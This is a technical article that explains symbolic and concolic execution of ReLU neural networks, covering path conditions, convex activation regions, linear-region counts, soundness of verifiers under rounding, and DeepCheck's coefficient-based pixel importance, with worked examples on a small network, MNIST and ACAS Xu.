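# Symbolic and concolic analysis of neural networks: from single inputs to activation regions

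## Symbolic execution, concolic execution and neural networks as programs

Symbolic and concolic analysis of neural networks is a group of methods for reasoning about many inputs at once, starting from the record of a single run. The methods come from software testing, where a test covers only one input. A run of an ordinary program can be described by the branches it took, and every input that takes the same branches goes through the same computation. Networks built from a common kind of artificial neuron can be described in a similar way, because each neuron is either on or off during a run. Researchers record this on/off pattern, work out which other inputs produce it, and check whether the network gives all of them the same answer.

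Symbolic execution of software is some fifty years old. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, presented it as a practical approach between testing and proof. Testing checks a sample of inputs and leaves the rest uncertain, while a proof covers every execution but requires someone to write an exact specification and then complete the proof. A symbolic run covers a class of inputs, and King argued that one such run may be equivalent to a large number of ordinary test cases.

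### A program with two branches

In symbolic execution a program receives symbols instead of numbers. Its variables then hold formulas, such as x − 7, and at each if-statement the analysis notes which condition sends execution one way and which the other. The conditions gathered along one route through the code make up the *path condition*: the constraints an input must meet to take that path. Gurfinkel (2020), in *Symbolic Execution*, teaches the method with a function of one whole number:

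```
r = 0
if (x > 8)  r = x - 7
if (x < 5)  r = x - 2
return r
```

Two if-statements allow four combinations of yes and no, each with its own path condition.

| x > 8? | x < 5? | Path condition | Example input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x > 8 and x ≥ 5 | 9 | 2 |
| no | yes | x ≤ 8 and x < 5 | 4 | 2 |
| no | no | x ≤ 8 and x ≥ 5 | 7 | 0 |
| yes | yes | x > 8 and x < 5 | none | none |

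The example inputs come from a *solver*, a program that decides whether any values meet a set of constraints and returns an example if some do. It finds none for the last row, because no number is both above 8 and below 5. A path like this, which no input can follow, is called infeasible. The 7 in the third row represents four numbers (5, 6, 7 and 8), and the 9 represents every whole number from 9 upwards. Inputs that take the same path share a formula, but their results can differ. For example, the formula for both 9 and 20 is x − 7, so the function returns 2 for 9 and 13 for 20.

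Exploring every path is easy for a function of this size. In larger programs, the number of paths usually grows exponentially with the number of branches, as the review article *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing* explains, and a loop whose exit depends on the input can produce infinitely many paths. Constraint solving also takes a lot of computation, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, still identifies it as the main bottleneck.

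### Following a concrete run

*Concolic execution* (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on an actual input while keeping the symbolic formulas and recording the path condition. Because the program has taken this path, the tool doesn't need a solver to show that the path is feasible.

*DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) demonstrated the method on a function of two integers, x and y. If x differs from y, the function tests whether 2x equals x + 10 and, if so, aborts with an error. Only x = 10 can trigger the error, so each random test with 32-bit integers has about one chance in four billion of finding it. The first random input, x = 269167349 and y = 889801541, passed the first test and failed the second, which gave the path condition x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10. The tool kept the first constraint, negated the second and solved for a new input, x = 10 with y unchanged, which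 triggered the error on the second run.

*Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics* (2019) gives the general recipe. If a run produced the path condition φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ (where ∧ means "and"), the tool picks one branch i and passes the solver

φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬φᵢ

so that the new input follows the old path up to branch i and then turns the other way. The constraints after i drop out, because beyond the turn the program may meet quite different tests. If no input satisfies the new formula, the tool tries another branch.

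The concrete numbers also help when the solver cannot handle a constraint. In an example from *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, a program compares x with the remainder of y² divided by 50, and the solver cannot handle squares. If the recorded run used y = 7, the tool can replace the remainder with 49 and obtain x = 49 as an input for the other branch. The analysis is then no longer complete, because fixing y at 7 can miss paths that need a different y.

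### A ReLU network as branching code

Godefroid and colleagues described a path condition as "an equivalence class of input vectors", and this notion carries over to neural networks. A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of neurons, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each neuron multiplies the values from the preceding layer by its *weights*, then adds up the products and a constant, its *bias*. A hidden neuron then applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during analysis. In a classifier, the output layer holds one score per class, and the predicted class is normally the one with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which analysts usually leave out because it preserves the order of the scores.

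Everything hinges on the activation function *ReLU*, max(0, z), which passes a positive value on and turns any other value into zero. A network normally has no branching, as Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledged, but they observed that ReLU translates naturally into an if-statement. In slightly simplified form, one neuron becomes:

```
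val = bias
for each neuron i in the preceding layer:
    val = val + weight[i] * output[i]
if (val > 0) return val; else return 0
```

The loop runs the same number of times whatever the input, so only the last line branches. A neuron is *on* if val is above zero and *off* otherwise. (The convention varies. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) counts exactly zero as on, which doesn't change the neuron's output.) Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no such branch, so the translation does not apply to them directly.

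Running this code for every neuron, layer by layer, computes exactly what the network computes. An input's *activation pattern*, the on/off status of every hidden neuron, is then a path through the program. The number of paths is finite because no loop depends on the input, but n hidden neurons allow up to 2ⁿ of them. For 300 hidden neurons, a small network by current standards, that limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

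Many of these paths are infeasible. *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (Böing, Howar and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which two neurons read the same single input with weights w and −w, so they can never both be on. In the paper's tests, only about 1% of the conceivable patterns were feasible, but the networks had just 19 and 38 ReLU neurons, and the share may differ in other networks. Even 1% of 2³⁰⁰ patterns would be far too many to enumerate, which is a good reason to start from the path of an existing input.

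### From one input to a region

The central idea has three steps.

1. Run the network on an input and record its activation pattern.
2. Collect the constraints that an input must meet to produce the same pattern. They form the path condition, and the set of all inputs that meet them is the *activation region*.
3. Choose an *output property*, a statement about the output such as "class 3 has the highest score", rewrite it as a constraint on the inputs of that region, and add it to the path condition. The rewritten constraint is the *decision condition*.

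Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, work with a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, neurons A and B in the first hidden layer, C and D in the second, and no biases. The score of class 1 is C − D and the score of class 2 is D − C, where each letter stands for the neuron's output. On the input (1, −1) the run looks like this:

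| Neuron | Value entering the ReLU | On this input | Status | Constraint on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | on | x₁ − x₂ > 0 |
| B | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 |
| C | 0.5A − 0.2B | 1 | on | 0.5(x₁ − x₂) > 0 |
| D | −0.5A + 0.1B | −1 | off | −0.5(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0 |

The rows for C and D add no constraints beyond the row for A, so the activation region consists of all inputs with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. In this region the scores are 0.5(x₁ − x₂) for class 1 and −0.5(x₁ − x₂) for class 2. The property "class 1 has the higher score" becomes x₁ − x₂ > 0, which holds everywhere in the region. One run on (1, −1) is therefore enough to prove that the network also assigns (0, −50) to class 1.

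A stricter property shows why the third step is needed. Suppose class 1 must lead by at least 2, so the decision condition becomes x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2. The original input just meets this condition, but (0, −1), which has the same activation pattern, leads by only 1 and fails it. Inputs with the same pattern share the same formula for the scores, and the decision condition selects the part of the region where that formula gives the required output.

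Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its value on or returns zero, so every constraint above is linear in the inputs, and together the constraints enclose a convex region. An analyst can therefore use *linear programming*, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. An analyst can also reverse the third step and use the solver to find an input with the same pattern but a different class. If this input differs only slightly from a correctly classified original, it is called an *adversarial example*. DeepCheck, the tool in the 2018 paper by Gopinath and colleagues, searches for such inputs by changing one or two pixels of an image.

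So far the pattern has covered every hidden neuron. A *partial pattern* sets an on/off requirement for some neurons and leaves the others free. In the small network "A on, B off" is enough to guarantee class 1, because the status of C and D follows from it. The rule is shorter, but it covers the same inputs as before. The requirement "C on, D off" reaches further. It is a *layer pattern*, a partial pattern whose constrained neurons all lie in one layer, and it too guarantees class 1. The input (1, 0) satisfies it even though B is on there, so this one rule joins two activation regions. (Of the 16 conceivable patterns in this network, six can occur.)

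The wider coverage of partial patterns matters for networks of realistic size. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that only the original input and a few close neighbours might satisfy a full pattern. Such a pattern would have tiny *support*, their term for the number or share of inputs in a dataset that satisfy a pattern. But a partial pattern leaves some neurons free to switch, so a single linear formula for the scores no longer covers all the inputs that satisfy it. The tool Prophecy therefore uses a solver to check that none of these inputs violates the output property, which can take a lot of computation.

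With less computation than a solver proof needs, an analyst can check the rule on *held-out data*, examples not used to find the rule. *Precision* is the share of inputs satisfying the pattern for which the rule's conclusion holds, and *recall* is the share of inputs with that conclusion that satisfy the pattern. A precision of 100% on held-out images is good evidence about further images of the same sort. Unlike a solver proof, it does not rule out a counterexample elsewhere among the inputs that satisfy the pattern.

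### MNIST and ACAS Xu

Much of the evidence comes from two test beds. One is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Burges, Cortes and LeCun assembled from data of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), its usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each of 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. A network therefore receives 784 numbers and returns a score for each of the ten digits. People recognise almost all the digits, so misclassifications are easy to spot. But nobody has a formula for what makes an image a 3, so an output property for MNIST can only concern the network's prediction. A proof that every image in a region gets the label 3 doesn't show that they all look like threes.

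ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes in the geometry and speeds of an encounter with another aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The system runs on lookup tables. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) puts their size at over 2 GB, too much for older avionics, and that of a proposed neural replacement at about 3 MB. The replacement consists of 45 ReLU networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, so the inequalities in output properties are reversed from those for MNIST classifiers, which select the class with the highest score.

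Unlike MNIST classifiers, these networks come with written safety properties. One property requires that, when the other aircraft is far away and slow, "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which would make it the least advised option. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) counts 34 networks that violate this property.

The networks also differ from the tables they are meant to replace. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of cases where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in 57% to 70% of cases where it advises a turn. Some of that gap could come from differences between table versions, since the networks compress an early prototype of the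 system. Either way, proving that a network gives "strong left" across a whole region of encounters does not show that "strong left" is the right advice there, which needs separate evidence.

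## What theory guarantees about inputs that share an activation pattern

Extending an analysis from one input to a region relies on two facts about ReLU networks. All inputs with the same activation pattern share a single formula for the scores, and they form a *convex* set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Gopinath and colleagues proved both facts in 2019, but the convexity result is older. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, cite a version of it from Raghu and colleagues (2017). The proof is short and exact, but it doesn't show how large a region is, which matters a great deal for images.

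### One formula for every input with the same pattern

The theorem applies to *closed* patterns. A pattern is closed if, for every neuron it constrains, it also constrains all the neurons that feed into that neuron, directly or through other layers. A full activation pattern is closed, and so is a pattern that fixes every neuron in the first three layers and leaves the rest free. A layer pattern for any layer after the first hidden layer is not closed, because it leaves the neurons in earlier layers free.

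For every neuron N in a closed pattern, the claim is that there are fixed weights W and a fixed constant b such that

value entering N = W · x + b

for every input x with that pattern. (The product W · x multiplies each input number by its own weight and adds up the results.) Mathematicians call a function of this form *affine*. The proof goes by induction: it establishes the claim for the first layer and then carries it from each layer to the next.

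1. A neuron in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs plus its bias. The claim therefore holds with the neuron's own weights as W and its own bias as b.
2. Now suppose the claim holds for all the neurons that feed into N. Those that are off send zero. Those that are on pass on the value they received, which is affine in x. N multiplies these outputs by its weights and adds its bias, and a weighted sum of affine functions is again affine.
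3. If the pattern requires N to be on, x must satisfy W · x + b > 0. If it requires N to be off, x must satisfy W · x + b ≤ 0.

Each inequality in step 3 restricts inputs to one side of a flat surface. Each side is convex, and the overlap of convex sets is convex, so the inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex region. The scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs, so under a full pattern they are also affine functions of the input.

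Step 2 of the argument depends on the inputs sharing an activation pattern. Otherwise, a neuron feeding into N could be on for some inputs and off for others. Its output would then have a kink where it switches, and N would usually have one there too.

An analyst can write the shared formula down directly. For a network with two hidden layers, let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the tables of weights and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the biases. Let S₁ and S₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Every input in the region then has the scores

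F(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Training fixed everything here except S₁ and S₂, which we can get from a single run. Multiplying out the brackets gives each score one weight per input number and one constant.

### Turning an output property into a decision condition

Suppose the output property is "class c has the highest score". Inside the region each score has the form w · x + b, with its own w and b, so class c beats a rival class j exactly when

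(w_c − w_j) · x + (b_c − b_j) > 0

The decision condition has one such inequality per rival, so an MNIST classifier needs nine and an ACAS Xu network needs four with the sign reversed. Adding these inequalities to the path condition leaves a convex set, which is never empty because it contains the original input. Every input in this set has the required output, which follows from the algebra without any search.

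To check whether the *whole* region has the output property, the analyst needs linear programming. For each rival class, a linear program finds the smallest lead of class c in the region. If all these leads are positive, the analyst can drop the decision condition because it excludes nothing. If any is negative, the region contains an input with the same activation pattern but a different class. A smallest lead of exactly zero needs further checking, because the input that produces it may lie on the border and belong to the neighbouring region.

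Gopinath and colleagues require the output property itself to be convex. The property "class 3 has the highest score" is convex, but its negation is not, because any of the other nine classes could score as high or higher. The inputs that satisfy the negation can form several convex pieces within one activation region, and an analyst has to treat each piece separately.

### The six regions of the small network

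The network with neurons A to D is small enough that we can list all its activation patterns. A and B receive x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, C receives 0.5A − 0.2B, D receives −0.5A + 0.1B, and the scores are y₁ = C − D and y₂ = −y₁. Only six of the 16 conceivable patterns can occur, because C and D depend on A and B. If A and B are both off, C and D receive zero and are off too. If only A is on, C receives 0.5A and D receives −0.5A, so C is on and D is off. If only B is on, C is off and D is on. If A and B are both on, C is on when B < 2.5A and D is on when B > 5A. These conditions cannot both hold, so the three possible cases are that only C is on, only D is on, or both are off.

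| A | B | C | D | Region | y₁ | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | on | off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 1 | (1, −2) |
| on | on | on | off | −x₁ < x₂ < (3/7)x₁ | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ | 1 | (1, 0) |
| on | on | off | off | (3/7)x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ (2/3)x₁ and x₁ > 0 | 0 | tie | (2, 1) |
| on | on | off | on | (2/3)x₁ < x₂ < x₁ | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 2 | (4, 3) |
| off | on | off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0 | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ | 2 | (0, 1) |
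| off | off | off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | tie | (−2, 1) |

All six regions are wedges that meet at the origin. Both scores are zero throughout the two regions with a tie, which together cover about 28% of the plane. Inputs that share a pattern are therefore guaranteed to share a formula, but that formula may not favour any class.

If a pattern is not closed, the inputs that share it may not form a convex set. In the table, the layer pattern "C off, D off" covers both ties, so (2, 1) and (−2, 1) satisfy it, but at their midpoint, (0, 1), D is on and class 2 wins. The two class 1 regions covered by "C on, D off", though, happen to form a single convex wedge of about 158 degrees.

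In general, a layer pattern covers a union of convex regions, one for each feasible pattern of the neurons that feed into the layer. With k such neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ regions, and no single linear program covers them all. However, the layer pattern does define a convex set in the space of values computed at the layer itself, so reasoning forwards from the layer to the output is easier than reasoning back to the inputs.

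### A decision condition that cuts through a region

In this network "class 1 has the higher score" holds either everywhere in a region or nowhere in it. A small change to one score ends this convenient situation. Let y₁ = C − D − 0.1, and leave y₂ = D − C as it was. For the pattern of (1, −2), the scores become

- y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1
- y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂)

and y₁ > y₂ now means x₁ − x₂ > 0.1. The region itself still requires only x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, because the hidden neurons have not changed. The decision condition therefore removes a strip along one edge. The input (0, −0.05) lies in this strip. It has the same activation pattern as (1, −2), but it scores −0.075 for class 1 and −0.025 for class 2, so it belongs to class 2. (The change also breaks both ties in favour of class 2.)

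### How far an input is from the edge of its region

An input deep inside its region tolerates larger changes than one near the edge. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance to the nearest boundary:

distance = the smallest value, over all neurons, of |value entering the neuron| / ‖W‖

Here W is the list of weights from the affine formula for that neuron, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The numerator measures how far the neuron is from switching, and the denominator measures how fast that gap shrinks as the input moves in the most effective direction.

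At (1, −2), neuron A receives 3 and has weights 1 and −1, so the shortest step that switches it is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. C and D have the same distance. B receives −1 and has weights 1 and 1, so its distance is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, the smallest of the four. Every input within this distance of (1, −2) therefore has the same pattern. In the modified network, the nearest input outside class 1 is much farther away, at 2.9/√2 ≈ 2.05. Crossing into another region changes the formula but not necessarily the class, so the distance to the region's edge can greatly underestimate how robust a prediction is.

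The original example from Gopinath and colleagues, (1, −1), shows how cautious the guarantee from an activation region can be. Neuron B receives exactly zero there, so the input lies on the region's boundary and its distance to that boundary is zero. An arbitrarily small increase in x₂ turns B on. The network still predicts class 1 on the other side, but the activation region alone doesn't prove it.

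For networks with random weights, such as those at the start of training, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least some constant divided by the number of neurons. They then measured the distance at 10,000 points while networks trained on MNIST. The average stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, whether the points were random or came from the training or test images. If this holds for 300 neurons, the average distance is between 0.0013 and 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one of 255 grey levels moves the input by 0.004. That change usually won't point straight at the nearest boundary, so the input may not leave the region. Still, a guarantee that extends only this far is weak for an image. Individual distances also varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to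 any particular input.

Some later results concern the distance to a change of class, which matters more in practice. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) derives a similar lower bound on the expected distance to the decision boundary for maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several affine functions. According to the paper, the analysis should also apply to ReLU networks, though with a different constant.

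### How many regions a network has

The number of regions indicates how many separate guarantees an analyst would need to cover every input. Much of the literature counts *linear regions*, the largest connected areas in which the network computes one affine function. An activation region can be smaller, because switching a neuron on or off sometimes leaves that function unchanged, for instance when a later layer is entirely off. There are therefore at least as many activation regions as linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick warn that many papers confuse the two, and that linear regions, unlike activation regions, need not be convex.

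Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, studied the largest number a network can reach with ideally chosen weights. For one hidden layer the answer comes from classical geometry. Each neuron contributes one straight cut, and n cuts divide a space with d input dimensions into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n items.

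Deeper networks can have far more regions because a layer can fold the input space. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so the next layer receives the same value for 3 and −3. A boundary at |x| = 1 in that layer therefore appears at both 1 and −1 in the original input. Each further fold copies the later boundaries again, so the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) lists many later papers that refined the upper and lower bounds.

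Networks with typical weights have far fewer regions than this maximum. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a network with random weights and biases, n neurons and d inputs has on average at most about nᵈ/d! regions, regardless of depth. The different counts for 2 inputs and 24 hidden neurons are as follows:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| All on/off combinations | 16,777,216 |
| Regions with ideal weights, three layers of 8 neurons | at least 9,472 |
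| Regions with ideal weights, one layer of 24 neurons | 301 |
| Average regions with random weights | about 288 |

In a network with a single input, a neuron adds a boundary wherever the value entering it crosses zero. It adds many boundaries only if that value crosses zero many times, which requires steep slopes or a carefully chosen bias. Random weights rarely provide either, so each neuron usually adds only a few. The folded constructions are also fragile. One of them, due to Telgarsky, computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 neurons, but Hanin and Rolnick found that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the weights and biases removed most of its structure. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that their regions survive sufficiently small changes, so random weights have some chance of producing them, though they acknowledged that this chance may be very small.

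Training could push a network towards the maximum number of regions, and the theorem does not exclude this, because the constants in its bound may grow as the weights change. Hanin and Rolnick tested this by counting the regions in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space of networks trained on MNIST. The number started near n²/2, dipped slightly and recovered. They also trained networks with 96 neurons to memorise random labels, which should favour having many regions. The count rose above its starting value of about 4,600, but only by a small factor. These networks are small, so the results only suggest that larger ones behave similarly.

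Even "surprisingly few" regions can be far too many to examine one at a time. For an ACAS Xu network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, the estimate nᵈ/d! gives about 20 billion regions, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. The theorem is even less useful for images. When a network has no more neurons than inputs, the bound is 2 to the number of neurons, so it excludes nothing for an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and 300 neurons. The low counts on MNIST cover only lines and planes through the input space.

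### Why one image's region holds almost no other image

How far one run generalises depends less on the total number of regions than on how many realistic inputs share a region. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured this sharing for several kinds of network trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. If n images fall into m regions, their *redundancy ratio* is (n − m)/n. A ratio of zero means every image has its own region, and a ratio near one means there are far fewer regions than images.

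The ratio was close to zero in nearly every trained network, and the exceptions were very narrow. In MNIST networks with a single hidden layer, it fell from near one in the narrowest networks to almost zero in wider ones, on both training and test images. So in networks of ordinary width, almost no other image in the collection shares the full activation pattern of a given handwritten 3.

The geometry makes this plausible. Along a line through the origin and an MNIST image, Hanin and Rolnick counted about as many regions as the network had neurons. Two different handwritten digits are far apart compared with the usual distance to a boundary, estimated above as 0.005 for 300 neurons. Changing ten pixels from black to white moves an image by about 3.2 (the square root of 10), hundreds of times that distance. Two images share a region only if *every* neuron has the same status for both, and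 over such a distance at least one neuron is likely to switch.

He and colleagues also tried random inputs, drawn evenly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin. For these the ratio exceeded 0.8, so many random inputs shared regions. They suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones largely unchanged, and their measurements of region width fit this idea. But the comparison is not quite fair, because no two points in the ball are more than 2 apart, while two digits can easily be farther apart than that. This alone would make the random inputs share regions more often.

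An activation region that contains only one known image is still useful in a search for adversarial examples, because it also contains infinitely many slightly altered versions of that image, which are the inputs that matter in such a search. The region is of little use for a rule such as "images like this one are threes", because hardly any other image of a three lies in it.

In the same experiments, He and colleagues gave only the on/off patterns of MNIST images to a simple classifier, which assigns each pattern the label of the most similar known patterns. Its accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.5% across five convolutional networks. Images of the same digit evidently agree on many neurons, even though they almost never agree on all of them. A partial pattern that keeps only the right neurons could therefore cover many images, though the network might not compute the same formula for all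 of them.

### Layers that break the argument

The proof requires every layer to be piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of a finite number of affine pieces. ReLU has two pieces. Hanin and Rolnick extend the convexity result to any continuous piecewise linear activation function, provided that the pattern records which piece each neuron uses. On and off are enough for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. If either function is capped at a maximum value, it has three pieces and its pattern needs three symbols. Convolutional layers are affine, so the proof covers them too. It also covers max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, if the analyst records which value was the largest.

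These guarantees do not extend to smooth activation functions. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes GELU, a common alternative to ReLU, as a smooth approximation to it, but the proof requires exact linearity. One can still group inputs by whether the value entering each neuron is positive, but within each group the output is a nonlinear function of the input, and the group need not be convex.

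A network with a single input x shows how this fails. One neuron applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to x, another applies it to 2x, and a third receives σ(x) − σ(2x) + 0.1.

| x | Values entering the first two neurons | Value entering the third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | −0.050 |
| 5 | 5 and 10 | 0.093 |

The inputs 0.1 and 5 have the same pattern, since all three values are positive for both, but the input 1 between them has a different pattern. If ReLU replaced the sigmoid, the third value for positive x would be 0.1 − x, which is positive only below 0.1, so the inputs with this pattern would form a single interval.

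Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind current language models, breaks the guarantee for a similar reason. An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each position in the text. It obtains the weights by comparing positions and passing the resulting scores through softmax, which uses exponentials. The layer therefore multiplies weights by vectors that both depend on the input, even when the status of every ReLU elsewhere in the network is fixed. For two positions, each softmax weight is the sigmoid of a difference between scores, so the curvature in the example above appears here too. An analyst can leave out a classifier's final softmax but not this one, because later layers use its output.

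Part of the theorem still holds when only the first few layers of a network are piecewise linear. A closed pattern over those layers defines a convex region of inputs, but the final scores no longer have an affine formula on that region, so the decision condition is no longer linear.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic and networks that round

The theorem treats weights, inputs and sums as exact real numbers. Computers store most numbers only approximately and round after each operation, which can change whether a neuron is on or off. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The exact sum is zero, so the neuron should be off, but adding the numbers in that order in double precision gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which turns it on. The order of addition can also affect the result, so the same network may behave slightly differently on different hardware.

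Rounding inside a proof tool is more worrying, because the tool may then declare a false statement proved. A verifier is *sound* if this never happens. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Tsao and Talbot tested four established verifiers and their own tool, JET, on nine problems from a benchmark of networks with one hidden layer. They allowed five minutes for each problem and switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that many verifiers run before attempting a proof.

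Two of the established tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, gave wrong answers. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN declared two networks safe even though other tools found counterexamples, and on a GPU it repeated one of these errors. The GPU version of PyRAT made both errors. Marabou and NeuralSAT gave no wrong answers, although NeuralSAT crashed on one problem.

Tsao and Talbot blame rounding errors, which is plausible, but the test does not isolate the cause. PyRAT's version for standard processors controls its rounding, so it would have made a good comparison, but it ran out of time on both problems. Nine problems are also too few to estimate how often such errors occur. In the 2025 verification competition, with the searches for counterexamples switched on, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on the full benchmark of 100 problems.

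JET guards against rounding errors by computing an interval for every value instead of a single number. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact value always lies between them. If a neuron's interval contains zero, JET does not decide whether the neuron is active. JET gave no wrong answers, but this caution limited it to solving two of the nine problems.

A single activation region is easier to analyze than a whole network, because the analyst already knows the status of every neuron and has only linear inequalities to check. Every stored weight is a fraction, so the analyst can check these inequalities in exact arithmetic and prove results about the network as a mathematical function. The program that runs the network still rounds its sums, so near the edge of the region it may record a different pattern from the one in the proof. This usually has little effect on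 the scores, because a ReLU network's output has no jumps at a boundary. Rounding could change the predicted class mainly where two scores are almost equal, so the analyst can allow for it by requiring the winning class to lead by more than the largest error that rounding could cause.

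## Symbolic execution of one path and of all paths

Once we know which neurons are on for an input, we can multiply out the weights to get the formula for the scores in that input's activation region. The tool DeepCheck (Gopinath et al., 2018) builds this formula while the network runs, following only the path of the given input. Other tools follow every path to get the formula for every region, but this works only for small networks.

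### Carrying coefficients through a run

DeepCheck gives each neuron an array of coefficients, one per input pixel, alongside its ordinary value. The array for pixel j starts with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Each neuron combines the arrays from the preceding layer, using the same weights it applies to their values. It passes the result on unchanged if it is active, and DeepCheck sets the array to zero if it is not.

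The 2018 paper gives the resulting formula for a class score as a sum of coefficients times pixels, which leaves out a constant that comes from the biases. A later version of the work, by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* (2019), includes it. With the constant added, the code for one hidden neuron is:

```
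val = bias;  const = bias;  coef = (0, ..., 0)
for each neuron i in the preceding layer:
    val   = val   + weight[i] * val_of[i]
    coef  = coef  + weight[i] * coef_of[i]
    const = const + weight[i] * const_of[i]
if (val <= 0)  val = 0;  const = 0;  coef = (0, ..., 0)
```

The output layer skips the last line. Here is the calculation for the small network with neurons A to D, in the modified version where y₁ = C − D − 0.1, on the input (1, −2):

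| Neuron or score | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Constant | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | on |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | off, so all become 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | on |
| D | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | off, so all become 0 |
| y₁ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 | |
| y₂ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | |

The last two rows are the formulas for the whole region. The constant can decide the class. For example, the input (0, −0.05) belongs to class 2, but without the constant it would score 0.025 for class 1 and −0.025 for class 2.

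Standard concolic tools could in principle build the same formulas, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that these tools can take a long time on even one path. A path condition with a single unknown can also be hard for a solver to handle, because the formulas are simple but very long. The arrays avoid this by simplifying each formula as soon as it arises.

### Three scores for the importance of a pixel

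DeepCheck uses the coefficients to rank the pixels of an image. It takes the formula for the predicted class and computes one of three scores for each pixel:

- *co* is the coefficient itself, with its sign.
- *abs* is the absolute value of the coefficient.
- *coi* is the coefficient times the pixel's value in this image.

In the example above, co ranks x₁ first (0.5 against −0.5), abs gives a tie, and coi ranks x₂ first (1 against 0.5). The coi scores and the constant always add up to the class score, here 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.4, so coi divides the score among the inputs. Co and abs describe how the score would respond to a change in an input.

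None of this strictly requires symbolic execution, because within a region each coefficient equals the partial derivative of the score with respect to its pixel, which standard machine learning software can compute. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that other gradient-based methods could supply the ranking, but they use the coefficients because they need them for their search anyway.

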